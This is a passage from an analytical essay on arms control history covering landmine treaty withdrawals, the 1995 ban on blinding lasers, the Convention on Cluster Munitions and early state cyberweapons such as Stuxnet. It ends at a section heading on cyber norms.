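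All five withdrawing states had voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty and had condemned Russia's use of mines. Some are now preparing to make mines. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Finland is moving to restart domestic production. In Poland, the army was still consulting manufacturers in July 2026, and BELMA, a firm in Bydgoszcz, hoped to make millions of mines, according to Geekweek's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony*.

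The United States, which is not a party to the treaty, has also loosened its limits on landmines. In late 2024 President Joe Biden sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, breaking with the 1992 export ban. In December 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled Biden's 2022 policy, which had limited American use of mines to Korea. Commanders may now use self-disabling mines anywhere in the world (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*).

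Ukraine could not leave the treaty because it was at war. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending it until the war ended. Its foreign ministry says that Russia's mass use of mines since 2022 has given Russia an "asymmetric advantage". As of February 2026, about 132,000 square kilometres of Ukraine, more than a fifth of the country, may have been contaminated by mines and unexploded ordnance. *Landmine Monitor* has since found that Ukraine uses anti-personnel mines too.

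Ukraine's legal argument relies on a general rule of treaty law that lets a state suspend a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances". Ukraine says that when it joined the Mine Ban Treaty, it was relying on the 1994 assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States that they would not use force against it. ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) argues against this. Its claim that the rule does not apply during armed conflict is overstated, because the article it cites only leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects a treaty. Its other arguments are much stronger. The treaty applies "under any circumstances", allows no reservations, and prevents a member at war from leaving until the war is over. Its drafters evidently expected that members would want to use mines again if they were attacked. In December 2025 the other members formally declared that the treaty does not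 allow suspension.

Ukraine's decision to set the ban aside while fighting may damage the norm more than the five withdrawals, even though Ukraine has by far the better excuse. The five withdrew as the treaty allows and no longer claim to be bound by it, while Ukraine is still a member. If a member can set the ban aside while it is fighting, the ban protects people only in peacetime.

### Did the withdrawing states need mines?

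The campaign's best evidence comes from the armies of the withdrawing states. In January 2024 the Latvian armed forces advised against withdrawing. Their commander explained that mines were only a small part of a barrier, did little against mechanised infantry, and would tie up soldiers in watching the minefields day and night. In December 2024 the Estonian commander told a parliamentary committee that there was "currently no need" to withdraw. The Finnish armed forces had said in 2022 that they did not regard anti-personnel mines as critical. Ministers, rather than the armed forces, changed course, in Estonia's case within three months.

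This evidence does not settle the matter. The Estonian assessment concerned current needs, but the governments feared a war some years away in which they might have fewer allies than they had hoped. The fighting in Ukraine has also weakened part of the Latvian argument, because many Russian attacks now come from small groups on foot, against which anti-personnel mines work well. For countries with long borders and small armies, a minefield is a cheap way to slow an attack until reinforcements arrive. Still, the case that a weapon is necessary is weaker when the army itself says it can manage without it, and none of the governments has published a study showing that the mines are necessary. Finland carried out a review before it decided, but kept it secret.

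On the danger to civilians, the withdrawing states can reasonably say that they intend to defend their own territory, where they have good reason to map and mark their minefields. The forces that mined Cambodia and Angola took no such care. The campaign and the Red Cross answer that no mine is safe, whatever its design. Minefields are also hard to keep track of in a long war, when the front moves and records go missing. MAG, a British clearance charity, warns in *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) that armies now also lay mines from drones, which makes accurate mapping even harder.

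The UN secretary-general, the Red Cross, 101 Nobel laureates and at least 22 member states have protested the withdrawals, but most of the treaty's members said little. At their meeting in December 2025 the members expressed "regret" and called the departures a setback, which New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, criticized as too weak. The campaign of the 1990s had made governments prove that they could not do without mines, but in 2025 ministers from the departing states asked only for flexibility, and very few of their allies demanded that they prove anything more.

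## Blinding lasers

The CCW review conference that opened in Vienna in September 1995 was mainly about landmines, and the talks on them broke down. A committee also spent four half-day sessions on lasers built to blind soldiers, and on 13 October the conference banned them in a new Protocol IV. Renic's argument for regulating a weapon just before armies start to use it rests on this case. States have complied well with the protocol, but they gave up little by accepting it, and there were reports of laser injuries in war before 1995.

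### How a laser blinds

A laser needs little power to destroy a person's sight. The front of the eye lets in visible and near-infrared light and focuses it on a tiny spot on the retina, making the beam about 100,000 times more intense. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the beam burns the retina, and a very short pulse can also burst blood vessels and fill the eye with blood. No treatment reverses the damage. Watts quotes a researcher who, in a laboratory accident, heard a pop as a small explosion went off at the back of the eyeball.

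Armies already used laser range-finders to measure the distance to a target and laser designators to mark it for a guided weapon. Both can blind someone who looks into the beam, and some are technically much like blinding weapons. Human Rights Watch therefore distinguished these devices from blinding weapons by purpose. A range-finder helps another weapon hit its target, whereas a blinding laser does the harm with its own beam.

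Dazzlers, which soldiers use to temporarily overwhelm an opponent's sight, are harder to separate from blinding lasers. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer at the ICRC who took part in the negotiations, points out that a laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. For example, the maker of the Chinese ZM-87, a 33-kilogram tripod-mounted device, claimed that it could dazzle people ten kilometres away and injure their eyes at two or three.

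### The proposal of 1986

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, but states rejected the idea during the original CCW negotiations. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal because it caused unnecessary suffering. A few governments interested in such weapons objected, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. The conference only appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the matter at the UN General Assembly that year and the next, and met the same indifference.

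The ICRC began to monitor military journals for signs of blinding lasers, found them, and held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. The third meeting compared blindness with other battle injuries, because governments that opposed a rule argued that a soldier was better off blind than dead. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether existing law forbade blinding by laser, but most of those present wanted a specific rule and suggested a new CCW protocol.

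Opponents of blinding lasers argued that permanent blindness goes beyond what an army needs to put a soldier out of action. Human Rights Watch cited an estimate that half of those wounded in modern war return to duty within fifty days, whereas a soldier with a burned retina never recovers. Supporters of a ban also noted that no state still blinded criminals as a punishment, although many still executed them. Human Rights Watch rejected the claim that blinding was kinder than killing, arguing that troops would probably shoot the soldiers they had just blinded.

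Doswald-Beck recalls that many officials accepted that armies should spare civilians but found it hard to see why the law should limit harm to soldiers during a battle. Their doubt was reasonable, since ordinary shells also leave soldiers without legs and no treaty forbids that. The stronger argument for a ban was that blinding lasers would make lifelong injury the purpose of an attack rather than a side effect.

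### The brochure and the arms fair

The review conference's agenda had room for issues other than landmines only because Sweden kept pressing for it. In August 1994 Sweden and the ICRC each submitted a draft ban on blinding with lasers. Twelve of the thirteen countries that spoke supported the aim, but the conference was likely to require consensus.

The ICRC had published its experts' findings as a book, which was too long for a public campaign. In September 1994 it put out an eight-page brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with a cover picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The brochure described the depression that follows sudden blindness, and it explained how the lasers worked and why soldiers could not protect themselves. Goggles help only against wavelengths known in advance, and a laser can be built to use several.

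This was grafting in Price's sense, and it solved a problem for the campaign, which had no victims of its own to show. The comparison was loose, because most men blinded by mustard gas recovered their sight, so the injury from lasers would have been worse than the one in the picture. Medical associations, groups for the blind and veterans' organisations joined the campaign. The landmine campaign helped too, because the European Parliament and the Organization of African Unity endorsed a ban on blinding lasers in resolutions that were mainly about mines. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all.

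In the spring of 1995, the Chinese arms maker Norinco showed its ZM-87 laser at a fair in the Philippines, with a leaflet advertising its ability "to injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. In the United States, the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a laser mounted on an M16 rifle, was about to go into production, and the US Army said it could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. Doswald-Beck writes that these developments discouraged campaigners at first but ended the indifference of many ministries, which had expected such weapons only in the distant future, if at all.

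### The American reversal

By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons of this kind without fully fielding one. In the mid-1980s Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had condemned the prospect of Soviet lasers blinding soldiers. American military lawyers nevertheless concluded that blinding enemy soldiers on purpose was legal, and the army planned to buy about 2,500 LCMS units at $85,000 to $100,000 each.

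In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, five of them active. Members of Congress, led by Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums, had already written to the administration in favour of a ban, and 51 members signed another letter in July. The Pentagon reviewed its policy, and Defense Secretary William Perry found little support for blinding among senior officers.

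On 31 August the army awarded a $16.8 million contract for the first fifty LCMS units. The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations. Human Rights Watch welcomed the change but suspected that he had chosen the words to protect the LCMS, which the Pentagon classed as a weapon against optical equipment. That suspicion was reasonable, but on 5 October the Pentagon ordered the army to stop the LCMS programme. A senior official explained that the United States wanted to take the lead by giving up such weapons.

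Public pressure clearly affected the timing, since the review and the reversal followed within four months of the Human Rights Watch report. The pressure probably succeeded so fast because no senior officer was willing to defend the weapon. Without the reversal there might have been no protocol, because the United States could have blocked it under the consensus rule.

### What Protocol IV forbids

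Article 1 bans the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and forbids states to transfer them to anyone. Much of its wording came from Perry's announcement. The French delegation read "specifically" as "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose. The ICRC therefore pressed the delegates to spell out the meaning the Americans said they intended, and the final text covers a laser even if blinding is only one of its combat functions.

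Sweden and the ICRC had wanted to forbid blinding itself. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers would then face war-crimes charges for accidents with range-finders, and Britain said it would have to limit the normal use of its lasers, making other weapons less accurate. Germany's delegation replied that the conference should worry about victims of blinding, not potential war criminals. The compromise in Article 2 requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, including training their troops. Article 3 adds that the ban does not cover blinding as an incidental effect of legitimate laser use.

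The delegates left out a ban on production. Ten states wanted one, but four objected that it would require inspections that the conference had no time to negotiate. The delegates also defined blindness as visual acuity below 20/200 on a standard eye chart, although an eye specialist had told them that this measure suited cataracts better than laser burns. They dropped a clause extending the protocol to civil wars because its wording depended on the mines text, but they recorded that they intended the protocol to apply to those wars.

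The biggest gap concerns binoculars. The ban protects only the naked eye and eyes behind glasses or contact lenses, and Article 3 exempts incidental blinding, including by lasers used against optical equipment. But a beam aimed at binoculars blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could call such an injury incidental. This is a sensible reading of Article 3, but Article 1 still does not ban a weapon designed only to blind people through their binoculars.

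Fifteen governments told the conference that they wanted a stricter text. But governments agreed mainly because the text was narrow enough for every army to keep the lasers it relied on. In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), the lawyer Natalie Nunn recommends the same approach for autonomous weapons.

### Compliance since 1995

The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998. By July 2015 it had 104 parties, according to Watts, but Egypt, Iran, Syria and both Koreas were among the states that had not joined. Early compliance went somewhat further than the text required. The United States had cancelled a weapon it could have defended as an anti-optics laser, and Norinco appeared to have withdrawn its device from the market.

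*Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch memorandum to CCW delegates, stated that blinding lasers had never been produced or used in armed conflict, even by states outside the protocol. The production claim is too strong, because Human Rights Watch had itself described American prototypes and the ZM-87 in a 1995 report. The claim about use is hard to check, since an army that blinded someone with a range-finder could call it an accident. Still, there is no sign of the widespread use that the ICRC had feared.

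Later incidents have involved lasers that the protocol may not cover. In February 2023 the Philippine Coast Guard accused a Chinese coast guard ship of blinding its crew with a laser, according to Radio Free Asia's *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023). To show a breach of Protocol IV, the Philippines would have had to prove that the laser was designed to blind permanently. The protocol also governs armed conflict, and the two countries were not at war.

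### Was it a ban before use?

When the protocol entered into force, the ICRC called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that armies had not yet deployed on the battlefield (press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force*, 1998). The ICRC overlooked the Hague declaration of 1899, which banned gas shells before any army had them.

It is also unclear whether anyone had already used a laser against soldiers' eyes. Britain put a Laser Dazzle Sight on some of its warships in the early 1980s, and Doswald-Beck considers it the only blinding laser that any state had deployed. The British government, however, told Parliament in January 1995 that it had tested one system for temporary dazzling and then stopped. An American military intelligence centre thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the war between Iran and Iraq.

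The best-documented case comes from the Gulf War of 1991. An American soldier was looking at an Iraqi bunker through a laser range-finder when he saw a red flash from the bunker and immediately lost the sight of his left eye. Doctors found damage consistent with laser burns. According to *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995), the ICRC described him as one of the first known victims of the new weapon. But the Iraqis may only have been measuring the distance to him with their own range-finder. The United States had also sent two types of laser weapon, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf but did not use them.

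None of these cases is a confirmed attack with a weapon built to blind. On the available evidence, Protocol IV therefore banned blinding lasers before anyone used them, or at the very start of their use if the suspicions about Iran and Iraq are correct.

| Starting point | Year | Years until the ban (1995) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden's first proposal | 1973 | 22 |
| Suspected injuries in the Iran–Iraq war | 1980–88 | 7–15 |
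| Swedish and Swiss proposal | 1986 | 9 |
| Suspected injury in the Gulf War | 1991 | 4 |
| ZM-87 advertised for sale | 1995 | less than 1 |

### What states gave up

Most of the evidence suggests that armies gave up very little by accepting the ban. Human Rights Watch interviewed people who worked on the American programmes and concluded that the weapons had very limited military use. A gunner could not easily tell whether the beam had hit, or by how much it had missed. Against a sniper, the laser apparently had to be exactly in line with his scope. Watts adds that a laser hits only what its operator can see, so it reached no target that other weapons could not. The case fits fairly well with Royse's 1928 rule that states do not let others restrict their effective weapons.

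The weapon did have some military value, though. The US Marine Corps ranked a laser of this type fourteenth among 29 kinds of equipment it needed for close combat. Armies also had a selfish reason to accept a ban, because they feared the weapon would spread. Experts at a 1991 meeting predicted that rich countries would keep their lead for at most twenty or thirty years. The ICRC told the Vienna conference that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. That estimate assumed mass production, and the LCMS cost far more, but the ZM-87 showed that the United States would not be the only supplier.

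Armies also kept a partial substitute, because the protocol allows dazzlers. American forces carried visible lasers to warn people off when they covered the UN withdrawal from Somalia in early 1995. The air force laboratory that developed the lasers reported that the beam deterred threats because people expected bullets to follow. Some eye specialists doubt that anyone can build a laser that dazzles without any risk of permanent harm, so allowing dazzlers may lead to some of the injuries the ban was meant to prevent.

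Militaries have freely developed lasers for use against equipment. In August 2026 the US military used a laser in southern Texas to shoot down three drones belonging to Mexican drug cartels (Stone 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*). A few days later the US Navy's top officer directed the service to get high-energy lasers to sailors as soon as possible (Ceder 2026, *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights*). In war, Protocol IV would require crews using these lasers only to take feasible precautions to protect the eyes of people in the beam's path.

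## Cluster munitions

Governments gave up blinding lasers before any army depended on them, but armies had relied on cluster munitions for decades when governments meeting in Dublin adopted a treaty banning them in May 2008. The talks took only fifteen months, but seven states had first proposed a ban in 1974, and the idea then nearly disappeared for about 25 years.

### How the weapon works

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. One munition can cover an area the size of a football field. It suits spread-out or moving targets, such as airfields and tank columns, because it only has to land in the right area. Watts adds that cluster munitions reduce the number of flights an air force needs and let pilots attack anti-aircraft guns without flying at the most dangerous low altitudes.

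Some bomblets fail to explode when they land but may go off later if a farmer or a child disturbs them. Petrova puts the failure rate between 5 and 40 per cent, depending on type, delivery method and conditions. These duds act like landmines and are in some ways worse, because they have a large explosive charge and a sensitive fuse that makes them dangerous to clear. During the Kosovo war of 1999, the United States and Britain reportedly dropped 2,000 cluster bombs holding 380,000 bomblets. Scharre and Lamberth calculate that even at the specified failure rate of 5 per cent, nearly 20,000 would have stayed live on the ground.

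A more reliable fuse would leave fewer duds, but it would not help civilians in the area when the bomblets land. Both problems mattered in the negotiations.

### From the Second World War to Laos

Sweden reportedly fired mortar shells that scattered grenades in 1840. The first widespread use came in the Second World War, when German forces used cluster munitions against cities and Soviet forces used them against armour. American aircraft later scattered incendiary bomblets over Japanese cities. Nobody seems to have objected to the cluster design itself, because it didn't stand out after years of city bombing.

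The heaviest use came in Indochina, where the United States dropped about 270 million bomblets on Laos between 1964 and 1973. Roughly 30 per cent failed to explode, leaving an estimated 80 million in the ground, according to Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026). Since 1996 the national clearance agency has deactivated 2.08 million explosive items of all kinds, equal to less than 3 per cent of the bomblets left behind.

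The American pacifist David Dellinger saw the effects of cluster bombs in North Vietnam in late 1966. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie 2009), a history of the 2008 treaty, includes his account in its foreword. Dellinger noted that the pellets bounced off concrete and steel, and concluded that the bombs were meant for people. He also reported that some bomblets had timers and went off after the aircraft had left, when rescuers were at work.

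### Why cluster munitions missed the agenda

In February 1974 Sweden, Egypt, Mexico, Norway, Sudan, Switzerland and Yugoslavia proposed bans on cluster munitions and on napalm, the jellied petrol that American aircraft had dropped in Vietnam. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) included a protocol that restricted napalm and other incendiary weapons, but it did not address cluster munitions.

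Rosert (2018), in *Salience and the emergence of international norms*, attributes the difference between napalm and cluster munitions to salience, meaning the amount of attention an issue gets. Both weapons caused terrible wounds and were militarily useful, and the same states raised them in the same forums. But when she coded coverage in *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* from 1945 to 1980, she found that napalm received 7.3 times as much attention as cluster munitions. Reports of protests and other public action were 14 times as frequent for napalm. In UN General Assembly debates, the ratio was 20.6 to 1.

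Napalm attracted public attention earlier than cluster munitions did. During the Korean War, daily UN bulletins mentioned it in passing, and for about a year nobody protested. Then a newspaper described in detail what napalm had done to one person, and readers were shocked. Protesters took up the issue again during the Vietnam War, and in 1972 newspapers worldwide published a photograph of children fleeing a napalm strike. Newspaper reports of anti-war demonstrations never mentioned cluster munitions. Attention to them peaked in 1978, after Israel used American-supplied ones against civilian targets in Lebanon, then faded because no further events sustained it. People also readily associated napalm with burning, which they dread, while articles on cluster munitions rarely described the injuries.

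The same influence affected the diplomats. UN secretaries-general reported on napalm but neglected cluster munitions, and delegates cited those reports when they argued for a napalm rule. In 1976 the sponsoring states dropped their cluster munitions proposal because it had met resistance and agreement on other weapons looked more likely. Only Mexico tried again before the final conference, and it failed.

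Rosert's explanation is persuasive, with two qualifications. First, protests generated about half of napalm's coverage during the Vietnam War, so the attention was partly a result of the movement it is supposed to explain. Rosert accepts that the influence runs both ways, and the year of coverage in Korea before anyone protested supports her order of events. Second, attention can't be necessary for every rule. The 1980 conference banned weapons that wound with fragments invisible to X-rays. Armies had not developed such weapons, so governments hardly needed public pressure to give them up. Rosert limits her argument to weapons that armies want to keep, where it applies best.

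She has also proposed that success in restricting one weapon can delay action on another. *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, a summary of her dissertation from the Frankfurt peace research institute PRIF, describes how the norms against napalm and landmines had a "permissive effect" on cluster munitions. This fits the early 1990s, when campaigners discussed cluster munitions alongside landmines but decided to concentrate on landmines alone. That was probably good tactics, but it postponed action on cluster munitions.

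### From Kosovo to Lebanon

The war in Kosovo renewed debate over cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch, the ICRC and others called for a moratorium, and Human Rights Watch argued that duds were equivalent to anti-personnel mines. The prosecutor's office at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected the comparison. The United States used cluster munitions again in Afghanistan, and both it and Britain used them in Iraq in 2003. That November the CCW's members agreed on the protocol on explosives left behind by war, which dealt with duds of every kind but did not limit the use of cluster munitions. Several organisations responded by founding the Cluster Munition Coalition.

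In the summer of 2006 Israel fired as many as 4.6 million bomblets into southern Lebanon during its war with Hezbollah, which also used some. Watts describes this as a crucial tipping point. At the CCW's review conference that November, 26 states by Watts's count, or 30 by Petrova's, wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument on cluster munitions, but the conference could not agree on a mandate. Norway then surprised many delegates by announcing separate talks on banning cluster munitions with "unacceptable humanitarian consequences".

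### The Oslo process

Norway followed the method Canada had used for landmines and held the first meeting in Oslo in February 2007. Further rounds in Lima, Vienna and Wellington led to a final conference in Dublin, where delegates could decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. They adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 30 May 2008. Ninety-four states signed it that December, and it entered into force on 1 August 2010.

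Banning cluster munitions was in some respects harder than banning landmines. Armies thought cluster munitions more useful, there were fewer victims, and fewer states led the process. Australia, France, the Netherlands and Britain had backed the landmine ban but wanted to outlaw only old cluster munitions with high failure rates. The campaign and the leading states therefore started from a broad ban on weapons that caused "unacceptable harm", and any government that wanted an exemption had to show that its model was safe. Petrova argues that once the reluctant governments had publicly accepted a humanitarian aim, they could not easily reject its consequences. All four ratified the treaty.

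### The failure rate in Lebanon

The governments that wanted exemptions based their case mainly on newer bomblets that destroy themselves if they do not explode on landing. Israel had used bomblets of a fairly modern type in Lebanon, with a claimed failure rate of 1 to 2 per cent. In 2007 Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern reported that the rate there had been close to 10 per cent.

This evidence covered only one type of bomblet in one war, and a better fuse might fail less often. But governments had offered such bomblets as proof that engineers had solved the problem, and the failure rate in use was at least five times the stated rate. Campaigners also emphasised the danger to people in the area during an attack, which was a safer argument because better fuses could not remove that danger.

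### What the definition leaves out

The treaty bans conventional munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It does not cover munitions that release only smoke, flares or electronic effects, or those made exclusively for air defence. It also exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, provided each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruct device and an electronic means of deactivating itself.

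These conditions let Australia keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions. The ban still covers the American CBU-97, which also uses sensors to find vehicles, and a French shell with 63 self-destructing bomblets, which France withdrew from service. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the ban is less absolute than it sounds, because some states made sure they could keep weapons they already had. Even so, the conditions fit the harm fairly well, because a few heavy submunitions that each aim at a vehicle do not scatter explosives across a village. The negotiators treated a munition's ability to find its own target as a protection for civilians, while opponents of autonomous weapons see that ability as the danger.

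Another compromise, in Article 21, lets members fight alongside allies that may use cluster munitions. Watts considers it essential to the treaty's acceptance, but campaigners criticised it. In 2011 the United States led an attempt to add a rival protocol on cluster munitions to the CCW. Fifty members of the new convention defeated it with the help of the CCW's consensus rule, which had also helped to block a ban in 2006.

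### The intervals

The first rule specifically on cluster munitions was the full ban in the 2008 treaty, whereas landmines were first covered by a weak rule in 1980.

| Starting point | Year | Years until the ban (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported Swedish use | 1840 | 168 |
| End of the Second World War, the first widespread use | 1945 | 63 |
| Bombing of Laos begins | 1964 | 44 |
| Seven states propose a ban | 1974 | 34 |
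| Use in Kosovo | 1999 | 9 |
| Cluster Munition Coalition founded | 2003 | 5 |
| Norway's call for separate talks | 2006 | 2 |

Large-scale use of cluster munitions is harder to date than that of gas, because hardly anyone noticed the weapon in 1945, and Rosert's figures suggest that few did during the Vietnam War. The 63 years between 1945 and the ban therefore partly reflect inattention. The ban was adopted five years after a campaign was founded, the same interval as for landmines.

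### Compliance and erosion

The treaty's members have kept to it well. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that 42 of them have destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions holding 179 million bomblets. No member is confirmed to have used cluster munitions since 2008. The members include France, Britain and the Netherlands, which had all used the weapon, but not the United States, Russia, China, India or Israel. For some years, a few of these non-members also seemed to follow the norm. The United States is not confirmed to have used cluster munitions since 2003, apart from one unacknowledged attack in Yemen in 2009.

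The war in Ukraine has damaged the norm among states outside the convention. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions, and the United States announced at least seven transfers of them to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) notes that a Bulgarian company would help with the delivery. Bulgaria is a member of the convention, which forbids members to assist in transfers. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the convention. Russia cast the only other vote against it, while 138 states voted in favour.

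Other countries have used cluster munitions since mid-2025. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Iran fired them at Israel repeatedly in 2026, Thailand used them in its border conflict with Cambodia, and Myanmar has used them too. *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (Agence Kampuchea Presse, 2026) reports that the head of Cambodia's mine-clearance agency put the Thai total at 6 to 7 million bomblets. That would exceed the highest estimate for Lebanon, but it comes from one side of the conflict. There are also allegations that Israel used cluster munitions in Lebanon and that Israel or the United States used them in Iran. The campaign's researchers could not verify these allegations, one of them told The National (*Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions*, 2026).

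*Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*, the campaign's report, recorded at least 1,063 people killed or injured in 2025. That is nearly 240 per cent more than the year before, according to MAG (2026). Of these casualties, 87 per cent were civilians and 927 were in Ukraine. Attacks caused 946 of the casualties and unexploded bomblets caused 117, so in a current war bomblets do far more recorded harm by spreading during an attack than by failing to explode. The totals are minimums because many casualties go unreported.

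Lithuania left the convention on 6 March 2025, becoming the first state to withdraw from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to Cluster Munition Monitor (2025). Vanuatu joined six months later, so the convention now has 112 members. No other member had left by September 2026, but this is only limited evidence of loyalty because the four other countries that have since left the landmine treaty, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland, had never joined this one.

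## Cyberweapons

Elvira Rosert's study of cluster munitions suggests that a weapon can go unregulated for decades because few people notice it. Cyberweapons, software that damages or disrupts computers or the machines they control, are even harder to notice. Governments began discussing cyberweapons at the United Nations in 1998, before any well-documented case of sabotage by a state. In 2015 experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms for states' conduct online. The norms are voluntary, and several governments have apparently broken them since.

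### Which attack came first

Most early intrusions were espionage. In the late 1990s, hackers whom American investigators traced to Russia copied files from the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies. They broke nothing, and the law of war does not forbid spying, so few people would call this the first use of a weapon. But an intruder who can copy a file can often delete or change it.

Many accounts start with Estonia, where floods of junk traffic shut down the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers in April and May 2007, after the government moved a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn. Many suspected Russia, which denied involvement. Estonia was not at war, and the sites came back once the traffic stopped.

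*Why International Order in Cyberspace Is Not Inevitable* (Mazanec, 2015) lists two early attacks with a better claim to be uses in war. Israel is suspected of disabling part of Syria's air defences with a cyberattack before an air raid in September 2007. In 2008, similar floods of traffic hit Georgian websites around the time of the Russian invasion. However, the Syrian case is poorly documented, and the Georgian attack did no lasting damage.

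The clearest wartime case came on 23 December 2015, during the fighting between Russia and Ukraine in eastern Ukraine. Attackers took remote control of switches at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. The Stuxnet software had apparently already wrecked industrial machinery in Iran.

### How Stuxnet worked

The Belarusian security firm VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet in June 2010. The worm's target was almost certainly Iran's Natanz plant, which enriched uranium in centrifuges, tubes that spin about a thousand times a second. Small industrial computers called controllers ran the machinery, and they had no connection to the internet.

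The attackers got around this by infecting the computers of people who might visit the plant or work with it. According to the *Stuxnet Dossier*, the security company Symantec's analysis of the code, they began in June 2009 with organisations that had a presence in Iran. The software copied itself across office networks and onto USB sticks, using four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Eventually someone would plug an infected stick into a computer that engineers used to program the controllers.

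Stuxnet then checked that it had reached its target by looking for one model of Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors. The converters had to come from either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. If it found them, it rewrote the controller's program and monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they were running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It then raised their speed to 1,410 hertz for fifteen minutes and let normal operation resume. About 27 days later it slowed them towards 2 hertz for fifty minutes, brought them back to 1,064 hertz, and waited again. It hid the new code from any engineer who inspected the controller, and it turned off the converters' warnings.

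*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) showed that these numbers fit Iran's IR-1 centrifuge. The IR-1's standard speed was 1,064 hertz. At 1,410 hertz, its rotor wall would move at 443 metres per second, about the most its aluminium can withstand. Iran replaced around 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of those installed, in late 2009 or early 2010.

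Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation. IR-1 centrifuges often broke anyway, the fifteen-minute burst may have been too short for them to reach full speed, and nobody could confirm which converters the plant used. Iran's production of enriched uranium also rose in the following months. But President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

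Stuxnet counts as a weapon because its makers built it to break machines. It carried instructions to spin motors too fast, which would be useless for spying. By September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, some 60 per cent of them in Iran. It was still fairly discriminating for a weapon that spread by itself, because the sabotage code ran only where it found the right equipment. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has admitted responsibility.

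### Older weapons that surfaced later

Researchers have since moved the starting date back twice. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, analyses an earlier version that someone submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007. Its makers set up its control servers in 2005. This version closed the valves that let gas in and out of the centrifuges while it replayed recorded readings from normal operation. It also searched for equipment labels that matched the numbering at Natanz, which is stronger evidence of the target than anything available in 2010.

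SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes a sabotage program of the same name, compiled in the summer of 2005. The program altered the results of high-precision engineering software rather than damaging machinery directly, and it copied itself to other computers on the same network so that a second machine would give the same wrong answer. One likely target was LS-DYNA, a simulation program that public reports have linked to Iran's suspected nuclear weapons research. A list leaked from the US National Security Agency in 2017 told American hackers what to do if they came across particular programs. Its entry for fast16 reads "Nothing to see here – carry on". The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the program was probably American and used against Iran (Schneier, *Fast16 Malware*, 2026).

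SentinelLABS dates fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet. That is true of the Stuxnet version found in 2010, but the first version may have begun operating only a few months after fast16. Fast16 was built in 2005, but nobody has identified a victim, so its makers may not have used it that year. It stayed unexplained for 21 years, so someone may yet find an older cyberweapon.

### The eleven norms

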